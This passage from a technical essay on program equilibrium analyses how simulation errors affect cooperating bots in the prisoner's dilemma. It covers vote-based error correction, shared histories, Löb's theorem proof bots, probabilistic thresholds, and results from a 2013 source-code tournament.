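It then needs three simulations per level, or 297 on average at ε = 0.01. But all three reruns at the next level use the same stored result, so the next vote can't correct an error in it. Errors therefore build up along the chain again, though much more slowly. At δ = 0.01, the error rate per level is about 0.0003. With this rate, the formula for single runs gives c = 0.997 at ε = 0.1, 0.972 at ε = 0.01 and 0.81 at ε = 0.001.

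The bot can also store several results per level, such as three. Each is then decided by a separate vote among three simulations, one based on each stored result from the previous level. If one stored result is wrong, the other two usually outvote it at the next level. At δ = 0.01, the majority of the stored results goes from right to wrong about 1.4 times per million levels. This method requires nine simulations per level, and c is above 0.999 at ε = 0.01.

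For chains of unlimited length, storing any fixed number of results per level eventually fails. Makur and colleagues show that it is enough for this number to grow with the logarithm of the depth, if each new result is a vote over three randomly chosen results from the level below and δ is less than 1/6. In a tree without storage, the number of results per level grows exponentially with depth.

Von Neumann's own solution was similar. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same message, and read the message from whether nearly all or nearly none of them were active. According to *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs, 1989), replacing a circuit of N perfect parts in this way takes a number of unreliable parts proportional to N log N.

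Voting also helps if only one player does it. Suppose A's bot uses three-run votes and stores the results, while B's is an ordinary grounded fair bot. Each time A's bot reruns B's program, that program reads its own simulation afresh, so A's vote corrects many of B's misreadings as well as A's own. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, A's bot cooperates 95% of the time and B's 94%, compared with 67% if neither votes.

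### A second look after a defection

A majority vote treats both kinds of error alike, but between two grounded fair bots only false defections do harm. The rule of defecting only if two runs both show defection is therefore worth reconsidering. That rule failed with independent seeds, but when both runs use the same seed, an opponent can no longer use it to conceal deliberate defections.

If each run has a symmetric error rate δ, this rule lowers the false defection rate to δ² and raises the false cooperation rate to 2δ − δ². The two rates still add up to 2δ, so the fidelity and the largest ε that the incentives allow are the same as for a single run. The rule only replaces nearly all of the false defections with false cooperations.

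The table compares the rules at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, with one stored result per level and the same seed for all reruns:

| Rule | α per level | β per level | Cooperation between two bots | DefectBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1% | 1% | 66.8% | 1.06 |
| Two runs, defect if either shows defection | 1.99% | 0.01% | 33.9% | 1.03 |
| Three runs, majority | 0.03% | 0.03% | 97.2% | 1.03 |
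| Two runs, defect only if both show defection | 0.01% | 1.99% | 99.7% | 1.09 |

The last rule uses fewer simulations than the majority vote and does better, and DefectBot gains only 0.06 points more from it. It also brings two bots much closer to equilibrium, since the gain from switching to CooperateBot falls from 0.63 points to 0.006.

The bot can skip most second runs, since it needs one only when the first shows a defection. Between two of these bots, defections are so rare that the tree stays small even without storage. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the real program causes about 10 simulations on average, compared with 9 for single runs. The bots cooperate 99.99% of the time, and DefectBot earns 1.35. Raising ε to the incentive limit of 0.66 instead gives 99.5% cooperation but lets DefectBot earn 2.99. At ε = 0.1, the expected number of simulations stays finite as long as the error rate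 is below about 10%.

When A's bot stores nothing, this forgiveness gives B's owner little reason to make B's program more accurate. If B's program defects because of a fresh error, the error will probably not recur when A's bot reruns the program, so A's bot rarely punishes the defection, and B's owner earns an extra point from it. A deliberately sloppy program therefore acts like the occasional defector, with errors in place of random choices. With ε = 0.1 and an otherwise accurate simulator, B's owner could gain up to 0.09 points this way against A's bot.

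Voting can't correct an error that every rerun repeats. For example, a simulator might misread a language model's "I won't defect". If the random seed also fixes the model's wording, the second run produces the same answer and the simulator misreads it again. A seed that doesn't fix the wording may not fix the model's deliberate choices either, so the reruns could differ in what the model decides as well as in how it says it.

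Even a small share of repeated errors lowers cooperation noticeably. Suppose one misreading in ten recurs on every rerun, while the total error rate is still 1%. With the settings in the last table, cooperation falls from 97% to 90% under the majority vote, and from 99.7% to 96% under the two-run rule. More reruns would not correct these errors, but a second way of reading the answer might.

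## Programs that look back further or face several opponents

A bot can correct errors by rerunning its opponent with the same seed. Cooper and colleagues instead pass the seed on so that a program can simulate several players at several points in an imagined repeated game. Such a program can follow strategies that the grounded fair bot can't, including one that recovers quickly from mistakes when people play an ordinary repeated game. Whether that strategy still recovers when the simulations themselves go wrong depends on who shares the record of past moves.

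### A program that draws its own time step

The program counts the numbers in its seed that come before the first one below ε. This count, T, is its time step. If T is 0, the program plays its strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it works out the earlier rounds by simulating every player, including itself, on shortened copies of the seed, and then applies its strategy to that history.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the seed begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so T is 3. The program runs all the players on the seed from 0.04 onwards, which puts them at step 0. It then runs them on the seed from 0.88 onwards (step 1) and from 0.35 onwards (step 2). These runs give it three rounds of history, which it uses to choose its move for the fourth.

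A simulated program can't detect whether another program has removed numbers from the front of its seed, so it can't behave well in simulations and badly in the real game. The time step is also the depth of the deepest chain of simulations, which has the same distribution as the depth of the grounded fair bot's chain.

A time-step program has access to everyone's moves in every earlier round, including its own, so it can play win-stay, lose-switch (also called win-stay, lose-shift) or grim trigger, which cooperates until a defection occurs and then defects forever.

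### Shared and private randomness

In one version of the scheme, all the real programs receive the same seed, so they are all at the same time step and, if there are no errors, work out the same history. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, these programs can sustain any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. Such results are called folk theorems.

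The owners could create the shared seed without a central authority. Each would put a random string in the submitted program, and the programs would combine the strings so that no owner could bias the result by changing one of them. But a finite string can produce only finitely many steps. A program that detected the last possible step could defect, because nobody would be simulating it.

Oesterheld told Filan that a drawback of this scheme, compared with the original bot, is that the players must coordinate. The scheme matches a repeated game exactly only if everyone uses the same ε and the same source of random numbers. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still halt, but their behavior is harder to predict.

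In the other version, each program has its own private seed and uses it for all its simulations. Player A's program then simulates one repeated game and player B's simulates another, perhaps of a different length. This does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs are additively separable. The folk theorem still holds there, except for payoffs that the players could reach only by randomising together.

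Simulation with private seeds fails in games where players must punish together. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. If the first pirate runs off with the gold, he gets 14, unless both of the others have hired a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. With a shared seed, the other two can hire their lawyers in the same rounds, and cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/5. With private seeds, the first pirate can run off with probability 3/4 and earn at least 10.66 on average, because the other two often detect this at different times. Cooper and colleagues show that a much wider class of simulation-based programs also fails to sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

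Simulation errors bring the problem back even with a shared seed, because the seed coordinates the programs' random choices but not their mistakes. Suppose each of the other two pirates independently overlooks a defection 11% of the time. Both then hire a lawyer in only 79% of cases, and a defection that should have cost the first pirate one gold piece earns 10.04 on average.

### Grim trigger and the doubling of errors

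Grim trigger is the standard tool for proving folk theorems, and Cooper and colleagues use it in their proof. Suppose two time-step programs both play it and look only at each other's moves. Suppose also that each call has an independent chance α of a false defection, there are no false cooperations, and neither program stores any results.

Let c_T be the chance that a program at step T cooperates. It must read "cooperate" for every step from 0 to T−1. Reading all but the last of these is exactly the task of a program at step T−1, so that part succeeds with probability c_{T−1}. The program must then simulate the opponent at step T−1, which cooperates with probability c_{T−1}, and read the result correctly. So

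c_T = (1−α) × c_{T−1}²

Starting from c₀ = 1, the number of factors of (1−α) is 1 at step 1, then 3, 7 and 15, and in general

c_T = (1−α)^(2^T − 1)

With α = 0.01, the grim program cooperates 97% of the time at step 2, 86% at step 4 and 28% at step 7. At the same depth, the grounded fair bot would cooperate 93% of the time because it makes only seven readings. The grim program's tree contains 127, and an error in any one of them can cause a defection at the top.

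A program that also checks its own past moves does worse. Its tree contains 3^T − 1 readings, and it cooperates only 45% of the time at step 4.

More accurate simulators help grim trigger surprisingly little. When the error rate α is 1%, cooperation falls to a half just after step 6. Cutting α to 0.1% delays this by about three steps, to between steps 9 and 10. For the grounded fair bot, the same tenfold cut allows chains ten times as long.

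Averaged over random time steps with α = 0.01, two grim programs cooperate 48% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 6% at ε = 0.01. Two grounded fair bots with the same errors cooperate 92% and 50% of the time. The folk theorem needs a small ε, so its proof combines an unforgiving strategy with long histories, which is about the worst combination for a noisy simulator. Cooper and colleagues mention that punishments of limited length would also work.

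### Why win-stay, lose-switch stops repairing mistakes

Grim trigger doesn't forgive mistakes in ordinary repeated games either, so its failure here may not be surprising. Win-stay, lose-switch is a fairer test because it recovers from mistakes in those games. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if their moves differed. When one of two such players defects by accident, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate again two rounds after the mistake.

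Now let two time-step programs play this strategy with separate simulations. A program at step T simulates itself and its opponent at step T−1 and compares the results. Let e be the chance that a program at step T−1 defects. With a symmetric error rate δ, each reading shows "defect" with probability

y = δ + (1−2δ)e

The program defects if exactly one of its two readings shows a defection. The two runs have independent errors, so the chance of defecting at step T is

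e′ = 2y(1−y)

At δ = 0.01, this gives 2% at step 1, 6% at step 2, 23% at step 4 and 46% at step 6, while the grounded fair bot defects only 6% of the time at depth 6.

The equation holds because a single misreading anywhere in the tree changes whether two moves match, which changes the move one level up, and this repeats to the top unless a second misreading undoes it. The real program therefore defects whenever the tree contains an odd number of misreadings, just as the grounded fair bot does. At step T, this tree has 2^(T+1) − 2 readings, so a program at step 6 makes 126 readings and is exactly as unreliable as a grounded fair bot at depth 126.

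The repair fails because the two players no longer respond to the same event. Suppose a misreading makes A's program defect at step 2 in one simulation. A program at step 3 gets a defection from A and cooperation from B, so it defects. In a repeated game, the other player would have seen the same mismatch and defected too, and both would have cooperated at step 4. Here, a program at step 4 simulates both players at step 3 separately. One simulation contains the faulty run of A, while the other runs A again and probably gets the right answer. The program at step 4 then gets one defection and one cooperation, so it defects too.

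Without errors, this difference between simulation and a real repeated game would never appear. Every rerun would return the same moves, so the programs would all compute the same history without sharing a record of it.

With random time steps and δ = 0.01, two of these programs cooperate 69% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 52% at ε = 0.01. Two grounded fair bots cooperate more often, 92% and 67% of the time, even though their strategy is supposed to be worse at handling mistakes.

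### One record for both players

The remedy is to give both players the same history. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a way to do this. In one example, Alice and Bob each consider giving money to a charity but worry that the other will give too little. Each submits a program to a trusted third party, Cecile, who runs the two programs together and makes the donations the programs choose.

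With probability ε, Cecile's procedure starts from an empty history. Otherwise, it calls itself to produce a history of earlier rounds. It then gives both programs the same history and adds their pair of moves to the end. Only the last pair counts as the programs' real moves.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability 1−ε. Any pair of strategies earns the same expected payoffs in both, once the repeated game's total is scaled to an average per round. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as, very roughly, a decentralised version of such a device. The choice between central and decentralised simulation matters little when simulations are perfect, but a great deal when they contain errors.

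Suppose the device writes down each move wrongly with probability δ, and both programs play win-stay, lose-switch. They read the same list, so they always make the same move as each other. Their next moves depend only on whether the device recorded the last pair as equal, and since the two moves really were equal, both programs defect only if exactly one of the two entries is wrong. The chance of this is

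2δ(1−δ)

or 1.98% at δ = 0.01, at every step after step 0. Older mistakes have no effect at all. The loss is never more than twice the error rate, however deep the simulation runs, so this pair of programs passes the test for graceful degradation that the grounded fair bot failed.

The next table gives the probability of cooperation at each step. Error rates are 1% in both directions, except that the grim trigger columns include only false defections. (False cooperations would barely change the figures for separate grim programs, raising the one at step 6 from 53% to 54%.)

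| Step | Grounded fair bot | Win-stay, lose-switch, separate simulations | Win-stay, lose-switch, one record | Grim trigger, separate simulations | Grim trigger, one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 94% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 96% | 77% | 98% | 86% | 93% |
| 6 | 94% | 54% | 98% | 53% | 90% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 98% | under 0.1% | 83% |

With one record, grim trigger is still unforgiving, but the number of readings that must be correct no longer doubles with each step. At step T it is 2T − 1, so cooperation at step 7 is 88% instead of 28%.

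Errors don't build up even if the programs sometimes misread the record. Suppose the device records every move correctly, but each program independently misreads 1% of the entries. A program playing win-stay, lose-switch then defects 5.7% of the time from step 2 onwards. A misreading makes one program defect alone, but that defection goes into the common record, so both programs respond to it in the next round and the usual repair follows.

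A time-step program can get much of this benefit without Cecile if it stores its results. Every simulation in that program's run then uses the same stored moves, so the simulated players share one history. With win-stay, lose-switch, the chance of defecting is again 1.98% at every step after step 0. The simulated opponent's calls must also use the store, because if the opponent's program ran its own simulations outside it, their histories would differ again. The two real programs have separate stores, so they can still make different final moves.

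A common record also helps with the problem that two noisy grounded fair bots are not in equilibrium. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a program playing win-stay, lose-switch on Cecile's device earns 2.96 against a copy of itself. CooperateBot earns 2.61 against it, because once a recording error makes the program defect, its moves no longer match CooperateBot's and it keeps defecting until another error occurs. Two copies of the program are in a strict equilibrium as long as (1−ε)(1−2δ)² is more than 1/2. At δ = 0.01, this holds for any ε below about 0.48.

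The drawback is that win-stay, lose-switch does worse against DefectBot, which always defects. The strategy treats mutual defection as a reason to switch, so it cooperates in every second round. At ε = 0.1, it earns 0.47 against DefectBot, compared with 0.89 for the grounded fair bot, and DefectBot earns 2.58 instead of 1.33. An owner who expects many defectors should probably keep the simpler grounded fair bot.

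### What the equivalence assumes about errors

Kovarik and colleagues assume that the device simulates each program faithfully and shows the results to everyone, so their theorem doesn't cover errors, but some kinds are easy to add. If the device shows everyone the same wrong move, then in the equivalent repeated game both players misremember the past in the same way. If programs slip at the same rate in simulations as in reality, the equivalent game is a repeated game with slips. In that game, with a slip rate of 1%, win-stay, lose-switch defects 2.9% of the time at every step after step 0.

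An error that reveals whether a program is being simulated is more serious, even if it changes no moves. Kovarik and colleagues begin with a simpler device, in which real players watch one simulation and simulated players watch none, so anyone who sees a simulation must be real. No later player can respond to a real player's defection, so defecting is the better choice, and mutual defection is again the only equilibrium outcome. A recursive device would have a similar weakness if some detail on the screen were always slightly wrong in simulations, because programs could then cooperate when they saw the fault and defect when they didn't.

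Kovarik and colleagues are confident that no program could tell the difference in Cecile's case, provided her computer has no security flaws, because the programs receive only a list of numbers. They expect Cecile's task to become much harder if the programs interact with the outside world. For example, if Alice's and Bob's programs had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing copies of the banking systems.

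Setting a maximum depth limits how far errors can build up, but a known maximum also reveals which program is real. In one example from the paper, the device continues with probability 0.8 up to three times and then always stops. The real players see three simulations 51% of the time. A program that sees three must be real, so it should defect. A program that sees two then has nothing to gain from cooperating, because any program watching it will defect anyway. The same reasoning applies to programs that see one simulation or none, so no cooperation is left in the prisoner's dilemma. A larger ε also keeps simulations shallow, but without creating a last step.

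### Three players and one simulation

With three players, a program has two opponents to check. If it simulated both at every step and cooperated only when both cooperated, errors would double again. At step 6, with 1% false defections and a shared seed to make the programs halt, it would cooperate 28% of the time.

In some games a program can avoid this by simulating only one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own, and each defector adds 2 to its own payoff only. Each player earns 3 if all cooperate and 2 if all defect. Each player submits a grounded fair bot that picks at random which of the others to copy.

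The simulations then form a single chain that moves at random among the players. If all three use the same program, every program in the chain cooperates with the same probability c, which satisfies the same equation as for two players. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, they cooperate 92.4% of the time, the same rate as two grounded fair bots, and adding a fourth or fifth player would not change this rate.

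What the extra player weakens is deterrence. If player 1 defects, each of the others simulates player 1 only half of the time. Otherwise, it learns of the defection only if the third player has copied it. Without errors, cooperating pays for ε up to 1/3. Adding errors to the paper's calculation gives

ε ≤ 1 − 2/(3λ)

This limit is 0.32 at a 1% error rate and reaches zero at an error rate of 1/6, compared with 1/3 for the two-player payoffs used so far.

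### Punishing the right player

Copying one opponent works in that game because a defection punishes everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Who defected first does matter in the other three-player game from Cooper and colleagues, where ε can be at most 1/6 even without errors. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points each, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can do nothing, take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or do the reverse. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

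Suppose player 2 defects. Player 3 retaliates by defecting, and player 1 should take 3 points from player 2. Neither punishment is enough alone, since player 2 gains 5 points by defecting and each punishment takes away only 3. If player 1 simulated only one player at random and saw player 3 defect, it couldn't tell whether player 3 had defected first or was retaliating. Player 1 needs the whole history to punish whoever defected first.

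Here is what player 2 earns by defecting once player 3 retaliates:

| Player 1's response | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|
| Takes 3 points from player 2 | 5 |
| Does nothing | 8 |
| Takes 3 points from player 3 by mistake | 11 |

Cooperating earns player 2 six points. If player 1 never punishes the wrong player, player 2 is deterred only while player 1 fails to respond in less than a third of cases. If player 1's mistakes all consist of punishing player 3 instead, the limit is one in six. These figures assume a very small ε. If player 1 punishes the wrong player 5% of the time, the largest workable ε falls from 0.17 to 0.12.

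A single misreading can direct punishment at the wrong player. If player 1's program overlooks player 2's first defection but correctly reads player 3's retaliation, player 3 appears to have defected first. Filan raised a related worry in the interview, that a player who sees someone defect must know whether it was a punishment. Oesterheld thought this might not be an issue, because the simulator runs the other player on its own seed and can see what that player was responding to. That holds only if the simulations are accurate. When player 1 simulates player 3, the simulated player 3 may misread player 2 and retaliate for a defection that didn't happen. Player 1's history then shows player 3 defecting after a round where everyone cooperated.

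With separate simulations, such false alarms soon become common. Suppose the programs check both players' moves in every earlier round, and each move has a 1% chance of being a false defection. At step 4, player 1 is already punishing someone 55% of the time, because its history contains a defection even though nobody's strategy was to defect first. With one common record, the history at step 4 contains a defection only 8% of the time.

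In this game, a false alarm mainly harms player 1. If players 2 and 3 both defect, they share 16 points, while player 1 gets nothing and can only move points between them. Player 1's owner therefore has the most to gain from a common record, even though player 1 never has a reason to defect. A wrong entry in that record could still make player 1 punish an innocent player, but the others would read the same entry and could tell why.

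## Proving cooperation instead of simulating it

A shared record stops errors from building up, but the programs still have to run the whole chain. A program doesn't need the chain if it can work out its opponent's action from the opponent's code.

### How two programs prove that they will cooperate

The simplest program of this kind looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot and credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other. It is called "proof bot" here to distinguish it from the grounded fair bot.

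It isn't obvious that two proof bots should cooperate. To prove something about B, A seems to need a proof about what B can prove about A, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking around 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do. About 95% expected both searches to run out and both programs to defect.

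They were wrong because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It applies to systems of axioms that can express statements about programs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P is provable, each proof bot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

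The proof of the theorem avoids the regress with a sentence that refers to itself. For two proof bots, it goes roughly like this:

1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
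4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is Ψ, so we have just proved Ψ.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and so both programs cooperate.

The argument has a fixed length, however many levels of "A thinks that B thinks" one could imagine. It works equally well for defection, so the outcome depends on which one the programs try to prove. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will find that proof and defect.

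A real program can't search forever for a proof. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, and showed that two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough. The two programs and their limits can differ. Searching through all possible proofs in alphabetical order would take impractically long, but the result doesn't depend on the order. As Critch and his co-authors point out, two programs that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

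### One chance of an error

Suppose a hardware fault makes each proof bot overlook the proof 1% of the time, and neither program's reasoning takes such faults into account. Each bot then cooperates 99% of the time, and if the faults are independent, both cooperate 98% of the time. When two grounded fair bots have a 1% error rate and ε = 0.01, each cooperates only 67% of the time.

A single bug in the software that checks proofs can still be serious. It will probably recur in every game against the same opponent, and if it makes the software accept a false proof, the bot can cooperate with a defector and earn nothing, which a bot with a sound proof system never does.

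### Why certainty is too much to ask

Without errors, a proof bot and a grounded fair bot cooperate, as Oesterheld proved in the 2022 note. This result doesn't survive noise.

Even if its opponent always cooperates, a noisy grounded fair bot defects by mistake with probability (1−ε)α, or 0.9% at ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01. The statement "this bot is certain to cooperate" is then false, so a sound system can't prove it, and the proof bot defects. The noisy bot's simulations show this defection, so it cooperates only 10.9% of the time. The proof bot's owner earns 1.33 and the noisy bot's owner earns 0.89. Without errors, both would have earned 3.

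Reducing α to one in a billion would hardly change these payoffs, because any chance of error rules out the proof. This is much worse than the grounded fair bot's problem with noise, which disappears as errors become rarer. The proof bot would do better with a less accurate description of its opponent, because it would find the proof and cooperate if its axioms described the noisy bot as reading every simulation correctly.

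### Asking for a probability instead

The repair is to demand less. Let a threshold bot cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it with probability at least θ, and otherwise defect. The most that a noisy grounded fair bot can offer is

1 − (1−ε)α

or 0.991 in the example. A threshold above this value leads to defection, as before.

Oesterheld's argument for the error-free case also works for any θ up to this value if P is now the statement that "the noisy bot cooperates with the threshold bot with probability at least θ".

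1. If P is provable, the threshold bot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If the threshold bot cooperates, the noisy bot cooperates with probability 1 − (1−ε)α, which is at least θ.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, and by Löb's theorem it can prove P.

The threshold bot therefore always cooperates, and the noisy bot cooperates 99.1% of the time. At ε = 0.01 the noisy bot would still cooperate 99.0% of the time, because it runs at most one simulation, and the threshold bot it simulates never starts another.

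A program's seed fixes all its random choices, so a proof about a probability only has to count seeds, as Oesterheld points out in an appendix. Suppose ε is 1/8, which uses three bits, and α is 1/128, which uses seven more. Of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, 128 make the bot cooperate outright and 7 make it misread a cooperative simulation. It cooperates on all but those 7, which is 1,017 strings, or 99.3%.

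This assumes that the proof system's axioms include the error rate, which in practice someone has to measure. But an upper bound is enough. With θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proof works if the axioms include α ≤ 11%.

Another variant cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates with probability at least θ". For the noisy bot, this statement is step 2, so the variant doesn't need Löb's theorem.

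Critch and his co-authors had already published a threshold bot that is itself random. If it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. When two of these bots play each other, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q−1, or q² if their random choices are independent. At q = 0.99, both figures are about 98%. The same mathematics applies if the bot is meant to cooperate every time but accidentally fails 1% of the time.

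However, using the same number for a bot's own reliability and for the threshold it sets for its opponent leaves no margin. If one bot has q = 0.99 and the other has q = 0.95, the first can't prove that the second meets its threshold, so it defects, and then the second defects too. An owner should set the threshold below the reliability of any opponent worth cooperating with, which may be less reliable than the owner's own bot.

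### What the threshold gives away

A lower threshold tolerates more accidents, but also more deliberate defection. Against a threshold bot with θ = 0.9, the best reply is a program that provably cooperates exactly 90% of the time. Its owner earns 3.10, and the threshold bot's owner earns 2.70. Unlike the grounded fair bot, the threshold bot ignores defection up to a limit and punishes it completely beyond that.

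If the threshold is close to what the noisy bot can offer, neither owner can gain much by switching programs. At θ = 0.99, the owner of a noisy bot with ε = 0.1 earns 3.009 against the threshold bot and could earn at most 3.010 by switching. The threshold bot's owner can't gain anything by switching. The pair is therefore much closer to equilibrium than two noisy grounded fair bots, where an owner can gain 0.13 points by switching to CooperateBot.

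PrudentBot's θ is a different threshold, which concerns how often the opponent defects against DefectBot and, without errors, can be at most 1−ε. (Oesterheld's Proposition 10 as stated has PrudentBot defect when θ is exactly 1−ε, but the proof and PrudentBot's definition both imply cooperation.)

PrudentBot requires proof that the opponent will cooperate with it and defect against DefectBot, so with noise it needs two thresholds. At ε = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the threshold for cooperating with PrudentBot can be at most 0.991, and the threshold for defecting against DefectBot at most (1−ε)(1−β), or 0.891. Raising ε to 0.3 increases the first limit slightly, to 0.993, but lowers the second to 0.693. More grounding therefore makes a noisy bot more reliable but also makes it look more like CooperateBot, which PrudentBot is designed to exploit.

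### Recognising the opponent

A program can avoid the chain of nested calls without a general proof search. The clever compiler that Oesterheld described to Filan only needs to recognise a grounded fair bot to skip them, just as ordinary compilers look for particular shortcuts without being able to prove things in general.

Suppose a program fails to recognise a cooperative opponent with probability ρ, and defects when it fails. If both programs use recognition, each loses a fraction ρ of its cooperation, whatever the value of ε. With simulation, the loss is about α times the mean depth. At a 1% error rate, simulation loses 7.6% at ε = 0.1 and more at smaller ε, so even a poor recogniser could do better.

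Simulating the opponent when recognition fails would be better still. The programs' texts don't change between runs, so a failure will probably recur at every level. But if a tenth of pairs fail to recognise each other and fall back on simulation at ε = 0.1, the average loss is only about 0.8%.

It also matters where the recogniser is. Suppose A faces B's plain grounded fair bot, with ε = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, and A's recognition or proof search makes no mistakes:

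| A's method | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 92.4% | 92.4% | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Proof of certain cooperation | 0% | 10.9% | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Proof with a threshold of at most 0.991 | 100% | 99.1% | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Recognition in A's submitted code | 100% | 99.1% | 2.97 | 3.01 |
| Recognition only in A's own compiler | 100% | 92.4% | 2.77 | 3.08 |

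In the last row, B's bot simulates the code that A submitted, without A's compiler, so it still runs the long, noisy chain. A cooperates more often, but B can't see this and doesn't cooperate more in return. Each owner earns about 0.08 points more by leaving such a compiler out, whatever the other owner does. A tournament organiser could solve this by running every program with the same compiler.

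Wrongly accepting a program is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because an opponent that passes as a grounded fair bot and then defects earns 4. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes how hard this is to prevent. Its recogniser edits the opponent's code so that every simulation returns "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. One program defeats this check by cooperating only with opponents that would cooperate with DefectBot. Its edited version always cooperates, so the recogniser cooperates with the program. The real program defects, because the recogniser would not cooperate with DefectBot.

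A narrower edit catches this trick, but two of these recognisers still defect against each other. Neither contains a simulation to edit, so neither can determine what the other will do.

### Opponents too complex for proofs

Proof-based cooperation requires code that a program can analyse. Cooper and colleagues argue that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible. This is one of their main reasons for studying simulation, which only requires the ability to run the opponent. A proof bot defects against any network it can't analyse, even a cooperative one. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards people for writing programs that others can check, but that is little help to someone whose opponent is already a neural network.

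Filan suggested reading the theory less literally, as a model of players whose beliefs about each other are good but may not be proven. It is doubtful that Löb's theorem still helps such players. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Abram Demski notes that the theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "probably true". Demski's later post *comparing payor and loeb* (2025) explains that this is because someone can be confident that their belief about a statement is accurate and still think the statement is unlikely. The threshold bot avoids this problem because it has an ordinary proof of a statement about a probability, but a neural network that guesses its opponent will probably cooperate has no such proof.

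A related result, Payor's Lemma, may be more useful. The argument from Löb's theorem uses programs that cooperate if they believe they will all cooperate, whereas Payor's Lemma uses programs that cooperate if they believe that such a belief would lead them all to cooperate. Demski proved a version for probabilistic beliefs but was unsure whether its assumptions were reasonable. Yudhister Kumar's *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor’s Lemma* (2023) extends it to groups in which each member has its own threshold for cooperating. A commenter objected that one of Kumar's assumptions was false, and Kumar later described the post's framing as "somewhat confused". For now, this work seems too unsettled to build on.

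A program could also estimate a network's cooperation rate by running it many times. To be 95% confident that the rate is at least 99%, the program would need to see 299 cooperative runs in a row. But if the network simulates its opponent in turn, those runs depend on the same noisy chains of simulations, and with 299 runs at every level, the number of simulations would grow exponentially with the number of levels.

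Filan found it "intuitively compelling" to use a proof where one exists and to simulate otherwise. The argument from Löb's theorem still holds with simulation as a fallback, because it depends only on what a program does when it finds a proof. The fallback also means that a program no longer defects automatically when it can't prove that its opponent meets the threshold. Suppose a threshold bot with θ = 0.99 meets a grounded fair bot that misreads 2% of its simulations. At ε = 0.1, the fair bot cooperates at most 98.2% of the time, so the threshold bot always defects. If the threshold bot instead fell back on acting as a grounded fair bot with a 1% error rate and the same ε, both programs would cooperate about 89% of the time.

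## How often programs and people misjudge each other

Most of the examples so far use a 1% error rate because it keeps the arithmetic easy. Real measurements of α and β are scarce, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as predicting a program's moves from its code or working out what one person thinks another believes.

### Tournaments between programs that run each other

In 2018, Oesterheld tested the grounded fair bot in a tournament where programs could read each other's source code. Oesterheld's 2022 note cites the test for a version of the bot written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. That version reproduces its own text, so it can pass itself to the program it simulates. The note doesn't include scores, but the organiser of a similar tournament in 2013 published all the scores from that event.

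*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 programs, each with ten seconds per game to read or run its opponent. The top three ignored the opponent's code and moved at random. Three other programs always cooperated and scored 24, 26 and 28 points, so luck alone could shift a score by several points. A commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, and the average scores of the three cooperators differed by only 0.06.

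Over the 100 runs, the best program averaged 37.1 points. It apparently cooperates with CooperateBot and waits nine seconds before defecting against any other program. Its author reasoned that an opponent that ran it twice would hit the time limit and get nothing, instead of the one point for mutual defection. The runner-up never cooperated, although its author had meant it to copy its opponents and had expected much mutual cooperation.

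Other programs also failed to do what their authors wanted. One was supposed to simulate its opponent against a disguised DefectBot before deciding, but its author had hastily cut it down because of bugs. It ran out of time against the program that waits nine seconds and cooperated with the runner-up, which defected. Another entrant noticed that their simple program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, but didn't bother to change it.

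Faults like these will probably recur whenever the same two programs meet, so they are closer to shared causes than to fresh noise. Rerunning the tournament averages out the random moves but leaves the faults in place. The scores also aren't enough to calculate α or β, because they don't show what each simulation returned.

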